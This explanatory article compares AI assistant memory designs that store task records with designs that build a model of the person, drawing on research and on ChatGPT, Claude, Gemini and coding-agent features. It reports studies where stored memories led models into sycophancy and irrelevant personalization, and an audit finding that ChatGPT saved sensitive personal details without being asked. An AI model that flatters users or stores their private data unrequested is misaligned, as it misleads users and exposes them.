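# Should an AI assistant's memory store facts about tasks or a model of the person?

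## How an assistant remembers, and five kinds of thing it can store

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini has memory if it can use information from earlier conversations in a new one. Someone who mentioned being vegetarian in March can ask for a recipe in June and get one without meat. Usually, a program writes short notes about past conversations, stores them outside the language model, and adds them to the model's input when the user returns. Some notes record work, such as a deadline, a decision or an instruction about format. Others describe the user and may include conclusions the user never stated. Every company that offers memory has to decide how much its assistant should record about the user.

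### Why a language model needs notes

A language model generates text from the text it receives, using weights, which are numbers set during training that ordinary conversation doesn't change. OpenAI's developer guide calls each text generation request "independent and stateless", meaning that the model retains nothing from one request to the next. Even within a single chat, the surrounding software provides the continuity. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer who builds on Claude normally sends the full conversation history with each new message. Both companies also offer to store that history on their own servers, but OpenAI still bills every earlier message as input.

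A new chat starts with an empty history. *AI Meets Brain*, a survey of memory research (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), names three places where information could survive: the model's weights, the context window and an external store. Retraining the weights is expensive and can damage what the model already knew, so developers don't do it each time a user mentions a new job. The context window is the amount of text a model can handle in one request, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest windows now run to millions of tokens, so one possibility is to paste in every old chat.

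One reason not to give the model the whole history is that computation grows with the length of the input. Gou (2026), in *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, adds that long histories are full of repetition and out-of-date statements, which make the useful sentence harder to find. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, tested this on LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. A mid-sized open model answered 22.2% correctly when it received the history itself, and 78.0% when a search step first picked out ten relevant turns. The researchers capped the full history at 100,000 tokens by dropping the oldest text, and a stronger model might narrow the gap. Still, so large a gap suggests that choosing what the model sees matters more than showing it everything.

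Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of the harm that remembered information can do, give the simplest formal picture. The store for one user is a set of text entries:

M = {m₁, m₂, …, mₙ}

When the user types a new query q, the software joins the two into a prompt, where ∥ means "followed by":

p = [M ∥ q]

The model then generates its answer from p. A system that selects entries first uses R(M, q) instead of M, where R is the search step and R(M, q) is the part of the store it picks for that query. All the information the model has about the user's past is in p, where true and false entries appear in the same form, as lines of text.

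### Five steps, followed through one job change

Renata, an invented user, is an analyst in a hospital's finance department who wants to change jobs. In her first chat, she works on her CV for a job at an electricity grid operator, with applications closing on 28 March. She settles on a version that leads with her forecasting work and adds, "From now on, keep CVs to one page and use British spelling." In the second chat, she compares two job adverts, one from a start-up that pays more and one from a public utility. She asks four questions about pensions, notice periods and redundancy terms, asks nothing about the start-up's share options, and mentions that she has to live within an hour of her mother. In the third chat, she drafts a resignation email, asks for three rewrites, each gentler than the last, and decides to send it after her manager's holiday.

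Getting from these chats to a later answer takes five steps: extraction, storage, updating, retrieval and insertion. (*Agent Memory*, a 2026 paper on how such systems run, counts seven stages, because it includes taking in the conversation and generating the answer.)

Extraction is the step in which a language model turns a conversation into short entries. In the simple version described in *Thinking Ahead* (2026), the system keeps the full chat logs, and every few sessions a model reads them and writes "short, atomic statements" about the user's preferences, plans and past events. Other systems extract entries more often. Mem0, which many researchers compare against, does so after every user message, according to *RecMem* (2026).

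What gets stored depends heavily on this model's instructions. *DimMem* (2026) uses an extraction prompt that tells the model to profile "what someone is like long-term", including values and habits. In one prompt, *Mem-T* (2026) tells it to extract concrete, verifiable statements, such as "The API endpoint v2 is deprecated" or a statement about a user's preferred programming language. Of these two prompts, only the one in *DimMem* would encourage the model to write a character sketch from Renata's chats.

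Extraction also misses a lot. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models against human-checked annotations of 3,065 generated conversation histories. On average, the open models caught 15% of the entries worth keeping and the proprietary ones 18%. Given the correct entries, the models answered between 79% and 96% of questions. When the models had to build and search their own memory, the open ones averaged 48% and the proprietary ones 57%.

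An assistant can store its memories in a simple text file or a database, but what it keeps beside each sentence matters more. Provenance records whether an entry came from the user's words, a summary or an inference. Scope is the set of conversations in which an entry may be used. *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a memory system that links each entry to the turns supporting it, shows why scope matters. In its example, a programmer says in one conversation that she likes concise code and that her current project must run on Python 3.9. Her taste may carry over to the next project, but the version number should apply only to the current one. Similarly, Renata's one-page rule covers every CV she writes, but the decision to lead with forecasting belongs to one application.

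Updating keeps the store in line with later conversations. Leaving aside the removal of duplicates, Tao and colleagues write the store after session t as

Mₜ = ((Mₜ₋₁ ∪ Cₜ) \ Lₜ) ∪ Aₜ

where C is the set of newly captured entries, L the entries to delete and A any replacements. The formula is easy; deciding what belongs in L is harder. Suppose the store contains "Renata has to live within an hour of her mother." She might say that the assistant took this down wrongly and the limit is two hours. She might say that her mother has moved and distance no longer matters. Or she might ask the assistant to stop bringing up her mother, in which case the entry is still true but off limits. *HabitusMem* (2026) separates these three cases by giving each record a status as well as a claim, its evidence and its scope. A system that simply overwrites old text loses the distinction.

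Retrieval chooses which stored entries the assistant sees when it answers. The common technique turns each entry and the query into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and takes the entries nearest the query. Requiring a closer match can exclude relevant entries as well as irrelevant ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the required similarity from 0 to 60%, the share of test cases in which an irrelevant memory distorted the answer fell from 50% to zero, mostly because the search returned so few memories. Failures to use a relevant memory rose from 20% to 97%.

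A system can also skip extraction and search the old chats directly. Zhou and colleagues compared six systems that write entries with raw search, and none beat the best version of raw search on either of two benchmarks. The closest scored 64.0% against 78.0% on LongMemEval-S, and 53.9% against 56.2% on the other. Written entries did help with some types of question and when the prompt had little room. The result weakens the idea that an assistant needs a written description of the user to make use of past chats. But a model that reads Renata's three rewrites in the original can still infer, while answering, that she avoids conflict, and it leaves no entry for her to inspect.

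Insertion puts the chosen entries into the prompt, usually among the instructions that precede the user's words. Many deployed assistants skip retrieval and insert the whole store, but even then the model may use it poorly. *AMEMGYM* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026), a simulated environment for testing memory, sorts wrong answers by whether the system never wrote the information down, could not read it back later, or had it available and failed to apply it. The opposite failure is over-personalization, using personal information where it is irrelevant, repetitive or unwelcome.

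### What the three chats leave behind

The same three chats can produce five kinds of entry.

| Kind | What it is | Entry about Renata | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task record | An entry about work: a decision, a deadline, a project's state or a procedure that worked | "Grid operator post closes 28 March; CV leads with forecasting." | The closing date and the version she chose in the first chat |
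| Explicit setting | An instruction the user gave for future use | "One-page CVs, British spelling." | Her sentence beginning "From now on" |
| Stated personal fact | Something users said about themselves, including beliefs they voiced, stored as said | "Has to live within an hour of her mother." | Her remark in the second chat |
| Inferred preference | A liking or aversion the system concluded from behaviour and the user did not state | "Prefers job security to higher pay." | Four questions about pensions, notice and redundancy, none about share options |
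| Inferred disposition | A conclusion about a lasting trait | "Avoids conflict." | Three gentler rewrites and a postponed email |

A task memory stores task records and explicit settings. A person model is a stored description of the user, built largely from inferred preferences and dispositions. Stated personal facts fall between the two, and a designer could add them to either.

The kinds form a scale from specific to general. The closing date matters to one application and becomes useless on 29 March, whereas "avoids conflict" could affect advice about a salary, a landlord or a marriage. The more general items have weaker evidence behind them. Renata can check the date against the advert, but her rewrites have several possible explanations. She may need a reference from this manager, or simply like him. Her silence about share options may mean that she already understands them. Wang and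 colleagues give a similar example of a user who joined a swimming club, prefers classes with a supportive environment, and "tends to choose low-pressure exercise environments". Their system stores all three, and they require the general tendency to stay tied to concrete evidence. Errors in general items are also harder to notice. Anyone who looks at the advert can spot a wrong deadline, but an unnecessarily gentle email just looks polite.

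Memory entries about either work or the person can be stated by the user or inferred by the system. "User is vegetarian" is personal, but if the user said so, it is as well founded as any deadline. "This project favours speed over tests" is about work, but a system may have inferred it from a week of skipped tests, when the programmer was only waiting for someone to repair the test server. A company that promises to remember only work may therefore still store guesses.

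Papers define "factual" and "experiential" memory differently, so the research vocabulary does not help here. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides factual memory into facts about the user and facts about the environment, and uses "experiential" for lessons an AI system draws from its own past tasks. In *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), "factual" covers what the system read directly from a source, and "experiential" covers what it inferred from how the user works. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does separate source from content. It classifies each preference as explicit or implicit, and also as behavioural (tone, reasoning style, personality) or topical (interests, opinions, likes). But it classifies only preferences, so it has no category for a project's deadline.

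An entry's wording can also hide its source. "Offer Renata the gentlest draft first" reads like an explicit setting, and it is one if she asked for it. But if the system derived it from her three rewrites, it is an inferred preference phrased as an instruction. Only a record of where the entry came from shows which it is. Tao and colleagues put entries like this in a separate category for rules, learned through interaction and feedback, about how one assistant should work with one user. The phrasing does have an advantage over "avoids conflict", because it specifies what to do with a draft without describing her character.

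### Work only, or the person too?

The case for remembering only work and instructions is that users can check those entries more easily. Renata can confirm a deadline or withdraw a setting in seconds, but she can't easily confirm a judgement of her character, and she would have no reason to connect advice about her landlord with an email she once softened. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on cases designed to make them misuse stored information. In the median model, irrelevant memories distorted the answer in 53% of cases, and stored beliefs or attributes led to sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or candour) in about 97%. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that make models fail and counted a case as failed if at least one of three attempts went wrong. They still advise developers to keep inappropriate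 memories out of the store or prevent their indiscriminate reuse. Many of the entries that caused problems were beliefs users had stated outright, so the study also gives a reason not to store some personal facts that users state themselves.

But people's instructions leave out whatever a helper who knew them would take for granted, and Xu and colleagues observe that explicit preferences are informative but sparse. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* that the right procedure depends on who it is for. In their benchmark, 303 of 360 executable tasks need both personal and procedural memory. A system that stored the two separately completed 84.6% of the tasks that needed only one kind, but 77.9% of those that needed both. Tao and colleagues found that memory of the user and of the working relationship outperformed general task experience in all 20 models they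 tested.

Qin and colleagues built their tasks to need both kinds of memory, and their simulated users state each personal detail explicitly when it first comes up. Their results are therefore good evidence for storing stated personal facts, but little evidence for storing inferred traits. The results of Wang and colleagues come closer to supporting a model of the person. Their system, which stores general tendencies, answered 59% of the questions that required generalising to something new, against 42% for Mem0 with the same underlying model. It also divides and searches the history differently, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to storing tendencies.

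Suppose Renata now writes, "They've offered me the job. Help me reply." With a task memory, the assistant knows which job she applied for and which spelling she uses, but it may have to ask whether she wants to negotiate. With a person model, it also has the inferences that she prefers security and avoids conflict, so it may draft a warm acceptance that doesn't mention salary. If both inferences are right, she avoids a question and a letter she would have hated sending. But if she was gentle with one manager only because she needed a reference, the draft could cost her money, and she wouldn't notice because it would just look polite.

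## What ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants store

ChatGPT's first memory, in 2024, was a list of short notes, while Claude's first stored memory, in 2025, was a summary of the user's work. OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved toward storing more about the person, and both let the assistant write to memory without being told to. They differ in which subjects they exclude from memory and in how the assistant updates stored memories.

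### ChatGPT's saved memories

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 and launched it that April. ChatGPT kept a list of "saved memories", which users could open, read and delete one by one. From the start, the list covered more than work. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a user who wants meeting notes with headlines, bullets and the action items at the bottom, which is close to an explicit setting. Another example relies on a personal fact. A parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and when the parent asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

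Sources disagree about what prompted ChatGPT to save a memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the system that replaced the list in 2026, says saved memories relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* says the feature saved only what users explicitly told it to. But in 2024 OpenAI told users they could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself". Records from real accounts suggest ChatGPT saved most details without being asked.

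### What 2,050 saved memories contained

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained those records for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* through European data-protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. They recruited 80 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site where researchers find paid participants, and the users requested their data and donated it. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Germany, Italy, France and Spain.

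ChatGPT saved memories by calling an internal tool named "bio", and each call left a trace in the exported data. The researchers used these traces to recover 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 users, along with the user message just before each entry. In the conversations that produced entries, about one in eleven user messages led ChatGPT to save one.

The researchers found no request to remember anything behind 96% of the entries. They searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget", and only 84 entries followed a message that contained one. A keyword search will miss some requests. Renata's "From now on, keep CVs to one page" is an instruction for future use, but it contains none of the trigger words the paper lists. Those words are also all English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. The true share of unrequested entries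 is therefore probably somewhat below 96%, though the search would have to have missed a great many requests for the share to be much lower.

An unrequested entry can still be an accurate record of what the user said. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each entry together with the user's history and asked how well the history supported it. GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers rated 50 entries by hand and agreed with the model about 94% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 84%, but that measures how many of an entry's words also occur somewhere in the user's history, and a long history contains most ordinary words.)

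The entries with lower ratings show how ChatGPT comes to store inferences. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." GPT-4o rated that entry as weakly supported. The guess is reasonable and quite possibly right, but the user might have been choosing a present. The entry is an inferred preference, and ChatGPT would have saved the same words if the user had said they liked Nirvana. Another user asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy through the day, and ChatGPT saved that they wanted to improve their energy levels by adjusting their diet. GPT-4o rated that entry as logically inferred. Some of the low ratings are artefacts, though. GPT-4o marked a user's name as unsupported because the name was in an uploaded file that GPT-4o never saw.

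GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of the entries. It checked each entry for categories that the researchers took from a review of tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Of the entries with psychological content, 73% contained a desire, 16% an intention, 14% an emotion and 11% a belief. "Desire" covers any preference, wish, aspiration or goal, including wanting a cheaper dinner. A few entries are much more intimate. One records a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions, and another describes a user who feels lonely at times despite having friends and family.

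Most of the entries in the 52% describe what people want, which Dash and colleagues place between passing moods and lasting traits. The 52% is therefore not the share of entries that judge someone's character. In Renata's case, the typical entry would be closer to "wants to leave the hospital" than to "avoids conflict".

The audit's findings on sensitive information are harder to reconcile with what OpenAI had promised. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that it was steering ChatGPT away from proactively remembering details such as health unless the user asked. Using the definitions in European law, GPT-4o found personal data in 28% of the entries and the specially protected kinds, such as health and religion, in 7%. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants. These labels are less reliable than the others, because GPT-4o matched the researchers' labels only 74% of the time on a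 sample of 100. Still, by these labels about 140 of the 2,050 entries were sensitive, and only 84 entries of any kind followed a detected request. Even if all 84 were sensitive, ChatGPT would have written dozens of sensitive entries without a detected request.

Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might store from a message and suggests a less revealing wording. They taught open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-writing, in one version with just ten examples in the prompt, and then to rewrite messages so that they no longer describe the sender. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the rewrites as revealing less about the user, and two of the researchers found that roughly nine in ten kept their usefulness.

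The test was small, and the researchers chose messages that had immediately led to a memory, so it doesn't show how well the tool works late in a long conversation. Rewording also has a drawback that can't be seen in a single answer. If the same person later asks why they are sleeping badly, the assistant has no record of the cannabis and may miss the most likely explanation.

### Dreaming

The audit covers only the entries that ChatGPT wrote with the bio tool. In April 2025 OpenAI added a second kind of memory, in which a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" goes through past chats and selects what to carry forward. This process could draw on anything in the chat history, so users no longer had to cue ChatGPT to remember something.

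In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published his own profile from that period, after getting ChatGPT to print the text it was adding to every new conversation. Some of it is close to task memory, such as a long paragraph on software projects in Python and SQLite. Other parts describe his habits and tastes. According to the profile, Willison "frequently cross-validates information", enjoys a playful tone but always expects practical content, and is an avid birdwatcher "with a particular fondness for pelicans". The profile also includes usage statistics, in which 25% of recent messages were graded as good "interaction quality" and 7% as bad.

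ChatGPT must have inferred that Willison cross-validates information from his repeated requests for recalculations and alternative sources, since people rarely tell a chatbot this about themselves. That is an inferred disposition, though a mild one. Willison thought the details in the profile were well chosen, but he disliked having the text in every chat. When he asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume, the picture included a sign for Half Moon Bay, his home town, in the background. The profile covers only one person, and ChatGPT may have made errors in printing out its own input, but the profile is much more specific than anything in OpenAI's announcements from that year.

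The new version, which OpenAI announced in June 2026, replaces the list with a prose summary that ChatGPT keeps revising in the background. The summary has headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can switch back to the list where the option is available. OpenAI complained that entries in the old list went out of date and could contradict each other. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes the company's example of a store that held both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

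The new system can update an entry as time passes, even if the user never mentions the subject again. When a trip ends, ChatGPT revises "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This is useful for task records. On 29 March, the system could change the closing date for Renata's application from an upcoming deadline to a past one without her doing anything.

But the end of July doesn't prove that the user took the trip, so the updated entry replaces the user's own words with a guess. If the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, "You went to Singapore" is false. "You were planning to go" would have been safer. OpenAI doesn't explain how the system handles such cases.

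The range of source material has also widened. As of October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. The page doesn't give the criteria ChatGPT uses to decide which information is relevant.

OpenAI does publish its goals for the system. It wants memory to carry useful context forward, to follow the user's preferences and constraints, and to stay current as time passes. For the first goal, the company gives the model a prompt that requires a fact about the user and checks whether the answer uses it correctly. For the second, it might ask for meal ideas on behalf of a vegetarian. The third uses questions to which the right answer changes with the date. The Decoder and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*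 reported these scores:

| Goal | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: new dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry context forward | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Follow preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Stay current | no figure reported | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The gains are large, and the share of preference questions that ChatGPT answers correctly has more than doubled since 2024. But the tests are OpenAI's own, and by the company's description they measure whether the assistant uses a memory correctly when one is needed. None of the three goals covers ignoring a true memory that is irrelevant to the question, or understanding the user's character accurately.

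OpenAI's demonstrations show why the second omission matters. In one, a photographer asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a generic checklist. With memory, ChatGPT has a record of the camera, the housing and both makes of flash, and it names the part to order. That answer needs only a few facts about the equipment and no theory about the photographer.

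In the other demonstration, someone asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. ChatGPT builds the plan around wildlife photography and strong air conditioning, and ranks the city's famous hawker centres last because the user dislikes "cramped solo seating". OpenAI describes the user's tastes as things ChatGPT knows from past travel planning, which could mean that the user stated this dislike or that ChatGPT inferred it from a few restaurant choices. If ChatGPT inferred it, the user might miss some of the best food in Singapore because of a guess.

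### Claude

Claude started with no stored description of the user. *Claude Memory* (Willison, 2025) reports Shlok Khemani's finding that Claude kept no summaries, began each chat with no information from earlier ones, and searched old conversations only when the user asked. This resembles the raw search that beat every system with written entries in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

In September 2025 Anthropic added a stored summary for business customers. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* describes a memory of "professional context and work patterns", such as client needs, team processes and priorities. Each project had its own memory, and Anthropic presented the separation as a safeguard for confidential discussions. A background process rewrote the main summary once a day.

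Anthropic then extended the feature to individual subscribers. Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* reported that the company first tested whether memory made Claude more sycophantic or led to more harmful conversations, and adjusted the feature where the answers needed work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported that free users got memory in March 2026.

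The present design dates from August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a set of short files, one per topic, which Claude updates during a conversation instead of summarizing the conversation afterwards. Cowork, Anthropic's product for giving Claude longer tasks, uses the same files. A user can say "remember this", but Claude also saves information without being asked. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, Claude will have the new date in the next chat.

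Claude's memory also covers more subjects than it used to. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as of November 2026, describes both the new design and the older, work-focused summary, which a few organizations still have. It lists four subjects for the older summary: the user's role and professional context, communication preferences and working style, technical preferences, and project details. For the new design, it lists the same four and adds the people and places in the user's "work and life".

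That one line covers a lot of information. Renata's need to live within an hour of her mother had no obvious place in a memory about work, but it fits the new list well. Anthropic's own example is an update for the user's manager, where Claude's memory already includes who the manager is and how she likes updates written. So the memory can contain the preferences of someone who has never used Claude and doesn't know the entry exists.

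Anthropic has also loosened the boundaries around projects. In the August 2026 version of the help page, it still described each project's memory as a separate space. By November, Claude could use what it had saved in a project in chats outside that project, unless the user turned off "Use account memory" on the project's page. Claude still doesn't carry one project's memory into another. ChatGPT offers a similar choice between default and project-only memory, and users have been able to change this setting on existing projects since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. In both products, users who want to keep a project's memory fully separate now have to check a setting.

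Anthropic has a firmer rule than OpenAI on sensitive subjects. By default, Claude doesn't store information about topics such as health, race, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. Users can turn these topics on, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves something about them. Claude won't store some information even if the user asks, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status. OpenAI warns on its current help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

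Anthropic's rule sorts entries by subject, which produces some odd results. Claude won't save a user's stated gluten allergy until the user changes a setting, even though the fact is very useful for recipe requests. "Avoids conflict" is a guess about someone's character, and it isn't among the subjects Anthropic names, although the phrase "other similar areas" might cover it. The rule protects people from exposure of the kinds of information that societies have learned to treat as dangerous to reveal. It does much less to prevent entries based on weak evidence, which is the main objection to storing inferred dispositions.

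### Gemini

Google's Gemini has a memory that users fill themselves, either by typing what it should remember into a settings page or by asking it to remember something during a chat (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). These entries will mostly be explicit settings and stated personal facts.

Gemini can also use past chats and the user's other Google services, through a feature called Personal Intelligence. Google's *Personal Intelligence* explains that Gemini determines for each prompt whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer. The feature is optional, and users choose which apps to connect. Google's listed sources include YouTube history, saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping, and Google Photos, as well as "insights derived from" the photos.

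Viewing history is a different sort of evidence from a chat because it is purely implicit feedback. Renata knows she is telling an assistant something when she talks about her mother, but someone who watches four videos about insomnia at two in the morning isn't telling anyone anything. OpenAI has moved in the same direction with Computer History, a Mac app feature that is off by default and lets ChatGPT refer to the user's activity in other apps and on websites.

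### Tasks or the person?

None of these products is a pure task memory any more. The older Claude summary comes closest, because it focused on work and kept projects separate, but even that included "working style", which could be an instruction the user gave or a conclusion about how the user behaves. Claude's current topics are closer to a model of the person because they include the user's private life. Most of what Anthropic describes still seems to be facts about a situation, such as who the manager is, when the project is due and what the company is called.

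ChatGPT's synthesized memory is closer to a model of the person. It draws on the whole chat history and is organized around the user's life, and the one detailed public profile, Willison's, contains habits he is unlikely to have stated. Gemini is the hardest to classify. Google describes a system that retrieves relevant material when the user asks a question, which needn't involve a stored model of the user. But Google also refers to "insights derived from" a photo library. Such insights are inferences, and the phrase doesn't specify what they contain or how long they last.

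It is unclear how much of what ChatGPT and Claude store is inferred. Anthropic publishes the subjects Claude remembers but not the share of entries that users stated themselves. An outside audit of ChatGPT's old list estimated that roughly a fifth of entries rested on some degree of inference. Nobody has repeated that audit on the 2026 system, and the old figure may be a poor guide to it because the two systems write memories differently. The bio tool wrote one note at a time, usually from something the user had just typed. Dreaming combines many conversations, so it can turn three gentle rewrites of an email into a sentence about the person who asked for them. If ChatGPT has written such a sentence about Renata, it may not appear on her summary page, because OpenAI says the summary can leave out details that are "unsuitable" for it.

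## Recording tasks, decisions and settings

Coding agents, in which a language model reads, edits and runs a developer's code, store a narrower range of information than ChatGPT, which keeps a summary of its user's life. Developers return to the same project for months and don't want to explain each time how to run the tests or why the team dropped a library. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both keep such information in text files, and both companies publish instructions for using these files.

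Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two sets of files in Claude Code. Users write instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes its own notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory. By November 2026, Anthropic listed four types of note. "Project" notes cover ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that Claude can't work out from the code. "Reference" notes record where to find outside information, such as a list of reported bugs. "Feedback" notes hold the user's corrections and the approaches the user has confirmed. "User" notes describe the user's role, expertise and working preferences, so auto memory isn't only about work.

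### From a remark to an entry

The system first has to notice that the user has decided something or given a lasting instruction. "From now on" is an easy cue, but "Maybe forecasting should go first" isn't a decision yet. Anthropic advises people to use CLAUDE.md for corrections they also had to type last session and facts a new teammate would need, which works as a general test of what to record. Claude leaves out anything it can read from the code, such as where files are, because a copy would add nothing and could go out of date.

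People also change their minds within a conversation. Zhuang, Liang and Ren (2026), in *Pulse*, describe an assistant that saves nothing until a conversation closes, and nothing at all if the user abandons the conversation. The assistant keeps separate memories for the user and the project. It saves a preference to the user memory only if the user explicitly stated it as a lasting one, and it stores the supporting quote. It saves progress to the project memory when a tool confirms it, so it would record that an email was sent only after the email program reported success.

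Zhuang and colleagues write each record as

m = (c, s, ν, η)

where c is the content, s is either "user" or "project", ν is the time of the last update, and η holds the topic or project, the provenance and the conditions under which the record applies. Claude Code's notes are simpler. Anthropic documents a field for the type of note and another for the time Claude wrote it, but none for provenance. If a user says "always use pnpm, not npm" (two tools for installing code), Claude saves the instruction among its own notes, where it may sit next to something Claude concluded by itself.

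Claude Code handles scope more precisely. An instruction can apply to an organization, to one user across all projects, to everyone on a project, or to one user in one project. Developers can also limit a rule to certain files. In Anthropic's example, a rule about checking input loads only when Claude works on files that handle requests from other programs.

### Reversing a decision

Suppose Renata chose the forecasting version on 9 March because the grid operator's advert stressed forecasting. A week later, a recruiter tells her that the team already has forecasters and needs someone to control budgets. A complete entry and its revision could look like this:

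| Field | Entry 12 | Entry 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Lead the CV with forecasting work. | Lead the CV with budget-control work. |
| Kind | Task record: decision | Task record: decision |
| Source | Renata: "Let's go with the forecasting version." | Renata: "Put budget control first instead." |
| Reason | The advert stresses forecasting. | A recruiter said the team already has forecasters. |
| Scope | Grid operator application | Grid operator application |
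| Written | 9 March | 16 March |
| Expires | 28 March, when applications close | 28 March, when applications close |
| Status | Replaced by entry 19 on 16 March | Current; replaces entry 12 |

Pulse keeps both versions of entry 12, links the new one to the old one, and uses the current one in later searches. If it overwrote the entry, it couldn't tell Renata why her CV had changed, and she would have to start again if the recruiter turned out to be wrong.

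Codex has no such links, according to *The Memory Architecture Playbook* (2026), a guide for Codex users. After a team reverses a technical decision, the old memory stays beside the new one, and the agent may find the old one first. In Claude Code, Claude can edit its notes, but Anthropic warns that it may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. Users can ask Claude to check the instruction files for outdated or contradictory content, and Claude then proposes changes for them to approve.

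When an entry expires should depend on its purpose. Renata's CV decision should expire on the closing date, while "British spelling" should last until she withdraws it. Neither coding agent works quite this way. Claude Code keeps a note until the user or Claude edits or deletes it. It deletes session transcripts after a set period, so a note can outlast the conversation needed to check it. According to its guide, Codex removes memories that have gone unused for 30 days, regardless of importance. That could delete the steps for a yearly tax return but keep a trivial note that the agent cites every week.

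### Loading entries at the right moment

When a developer resumes a project, Claude Code loads the main CLAUDE.md files and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index to Claude's notes. Claude opens the notes themselves only when it needs them. This saves space, but Claude has to judge from one line in the index whether a note is worth reading.

A memory may also become relevant only halfway through a task. Zhuang and colleagues give the example of a traveller who prefers Sheraton hotels and needs a wake-up call. The agent retrieves both facts at the start, finds a Sheraton, and books it without checking whether the hotel offers wake-up calls. In Pulse, a second, smaller model monitors the main agent. It can do nothing, add a memory to the agent's input, or stop an action before it takes effect.

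The researchers tested Pulse on π-Bench, which simulates the work of people in five professions, and on MCP-Persona, which covers personal applications such as email and social media. Both benchmarks measure the share of checkpoints an assistant completes.

| When the assistant gets its memories | π-Bench | MCP-Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the start | 56.4% | 33.1% |
| At the start and during the task | 61.8% | 36.3% |
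| The same, with the power to stop an action | 71.9% | 46.4% |
| Best competing system | 63.3% | 36.5% |

Most of the gain came from stopping actions, which suggests that an assistant often has the right memory but fails to apply it. Before the researchers trained the second model, sorting Pulse's user memory by topic and its project memory into procedures and current facts also raised the π-Bench score from 61.2% to 66.5%. But all these versions held the same information about the user and the project, so the experiment can't show how much each kind contributes.

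### Why task records are easy to check

Renata can check entry 19 against her CV, its expiry date against the advert, and its source against her own words. Developers can also check Claude's notes, which are plain text files they can open, edit or delete. Anthropic advises them to write instructions concrete enough to verify. It recommends "Run `npm test` before committing", where anyone can look up whether the tests ran, over "Test your changes".

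Qin and colleagues tested assistants on simulated users and described two failures that illustrate why mistakes about a person are harder to spot. In one, a careers consultant had asked for status documents with titles beginning "Status Snapshot" and a section named "Schedule impact". The assistant lost both rules and produced a "Task-Status Review" with a section on "Schedule Implications", a mistake the consultant could see at a glance. In the other, an assistant sorted a user's email in exactly the format she had asked for, but it relied on a stored preference for automatically passing requests on to others. It recommended passing on an urgent note from her roommate, a trusted friend. The document passed every format check but failed all three checks on its personal content.

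An assistant may not follow a memory entry even when the entry is correct. Anthropic describes both sets of files as context that Claude tries to follow. For rules that must hold every time, Anthropic offers hooks, which are commands that the software runs at fixed points whatever the model decides. OpenAI's *Memories* similarly advises teams using Codex to keep required guidance in an instruction file or the project's documentation, and to treat automatic memories as a helpful extra.

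### Where task records fall short

The reason for a decision is easily left out of a record, and it can be hard to recover later. If entry 12 contained only "lead with forecasting", the assistant couldn't connect the recruiter's remark with the choice of CV. With the reason included, it could point out that the decision might no longer make sense. When an instruction file is too long, Claude Code suggests cutting descriptions of the code and keeping the rationale, which readers often can't reconstruct from the code.

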